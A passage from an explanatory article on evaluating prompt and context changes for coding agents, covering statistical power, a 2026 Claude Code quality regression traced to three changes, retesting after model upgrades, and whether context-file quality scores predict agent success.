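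A team with too few tasks can run each one several times. In the 3-point example, the variance of the paired difference is about 0.20. Suppose 0.19 of this comes from chance variation between runs, and 0.01 from the edit helping some tasks more than others. Averaging five runs per task reduces the variance to 0.19/5 + 0.01 = 0.048, so about 420 tasks would be enough. This raises the total runs per version from about 1,740 to 2,100, but running tasks is often easier than writing good ones.

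A small test that finds no significant drop doesn't show that an edit is safe. With 50 paired tasks, a team could easily miss a 10-point loss. Ruling out a loss of more than 3 points takes about as many tasks as detecting a 3-point loss.

Researchers have begun to automate parts of this work. *PromptPex* (2025) describes a tool that extracts the rules stated in a prompt and generates tests for them, which a team can rerun after each edit. *CASPER* (2026) proposes a way to choose which tests to rerun first. Its evaluation includes real revisions to the prompt of mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent. Neither method makes it easier to detect a small difference in performance with only a few tasks.

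### A prompt edit that made a product worse

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates in effect | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | A model setting |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The history, through the harness's code |
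| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | The system prompt |

Only the third was a prompt edit. It added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a regression. After the complaints, the company ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the edit.

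The edit was live for only four days, and Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, so the edit can't explain most of them. Anthropic also says the damage occurred in combination with other prompt changes, and it doesn't report how many tasks the evaluation contained. Still, the case shows how a plausible style instruction can affect code quality, and how a team can miss this if its tests don't cover the affected work.

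The second change was a code edit that altered the context. To reduce cost, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness then had all but the latest reasoning discarded on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Comparing recorded requests from the old and new harness would have exposed it only if the recordings included a session that a user resumed after more than an hour and continued for several turns.

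Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also plans a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce quality. Gradual release works well for prompts, as it does for ordinary software, because it limits how many users a bad edit can reach. But a bad edit can still go unnoticed, since Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

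### When the model changes

The length limits were part of an attempt to adapt Claude Code to a new model, Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. The edit also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so Anthropic has told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are for.

Old instructions can hinder newer models, as Anthropic found when it cut most of Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic once considered examples of tool use essential, but now finds that they restrict its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. It advises developers to make a tool's parameters self-explanatory instead. Claude Code's /doctor command helps users shorten their own context files and skills, but Anthropic has published no test of the command's effect on task success.

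Even an unchanged prompt needs retesting when the model changes. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on an instruction-following test, but was reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. A team whose software depends on those cases would find the newer model worse.

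The next upgrade lowered the average score on the same test by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact format could therefore fail even though a person reading the replies might notice no decline. These were single calls, not agent sessions. Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks on which the models' answers often varied, so fewer cases would probably change on easier work.

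Staying with the old model only postpones the problem, because providers eventually retire old models. A team can first run its existing prompt on the new model, then test whether removing old workarounds helps. This is much easier if the prompt's history records which model each workaround was for.

### Can a tool measure the quality of a context?

Automatic checks are easy to run, but most measure properties of the text whose effect on agents nobody has established. dos Santos and colleagues found at least one of six supposed faults in 91 of their 100 files. These faults include having 200 lines or more, a threshold from Anthropic's advice to users, and repeating rules that a code formatter already enforces. The researchers didn't test whether fixing the faults improves agents' performance.

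General writing checkers are even less informative. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) reports that PromptLint, a rule-based checker, found overlong sentences in 95% of 407 system prompts and vague quantities in 87%. Warnings that apply to nearly every prompt can't help much to distinguish good prompts from bad. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues scored context files with a standard readability formula. It rated short lists of commands as easy to read and detailed accounts of architecture as hard, although an agent may need the detailed accounts more.

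Checks for specific errors are more clearly useful, because a person can confirm that a file no longer exists or that two rules conflict. But a confirmed error may not affect the agent's work. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) makes this point about skills whose documentation doesn't match their code.

Bousetouane made the most direct attempt to validate a quality score for contexts. A panel of language models rates a context from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, including clear roles, consistent instructions and well-described tools. In 300 simulated conversations of 25 turns each, agents worked in customer support, healthcare claims or legal drafting with a poor, a structured or a hardened context (the structured one with added safety rules and confirmation steps). Correlations between ratings on individual criteria and related aspects of the agents' behaviour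 ranged from 0.40 to 0.63.

| Context | Average quality score | Average behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4.37 | 3.15 |
| Structured | 8.08 | 5.49 |
| Hardened | 8.68 | 5.16 |

Bousetouane had deliberately made one context bad, and it could be identified from its score, but a person could also have identified it by reading it. Of the two reasonable contexts, the one with the better score had slightly worse behaviour, although the gap is small enough that it might be due to chance. Bousetouane's own software produced both the context score and the behaviour score using panels of language models, so the two may share biases. The behaviour score combines several judgements and is not a pass rate on tasks with checkable results.

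*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) rates how much AI configuration a team has committed. After teams adopted coding agents, code quality declined mainly in repositories with no configuration. This is an association, and teams that write such files may be more careful in general. The paper leaves open whether more specific or better-maintained files predict better results.

No study has yet shown that any of these scores predicts whether a coding agent will complete more tasks. A fair test would be to score several plausible context files for the same repository, then run an agent with each file on enough tasks to detect differences in pass rates, and check whether the files with higher scores had higher pass rates.
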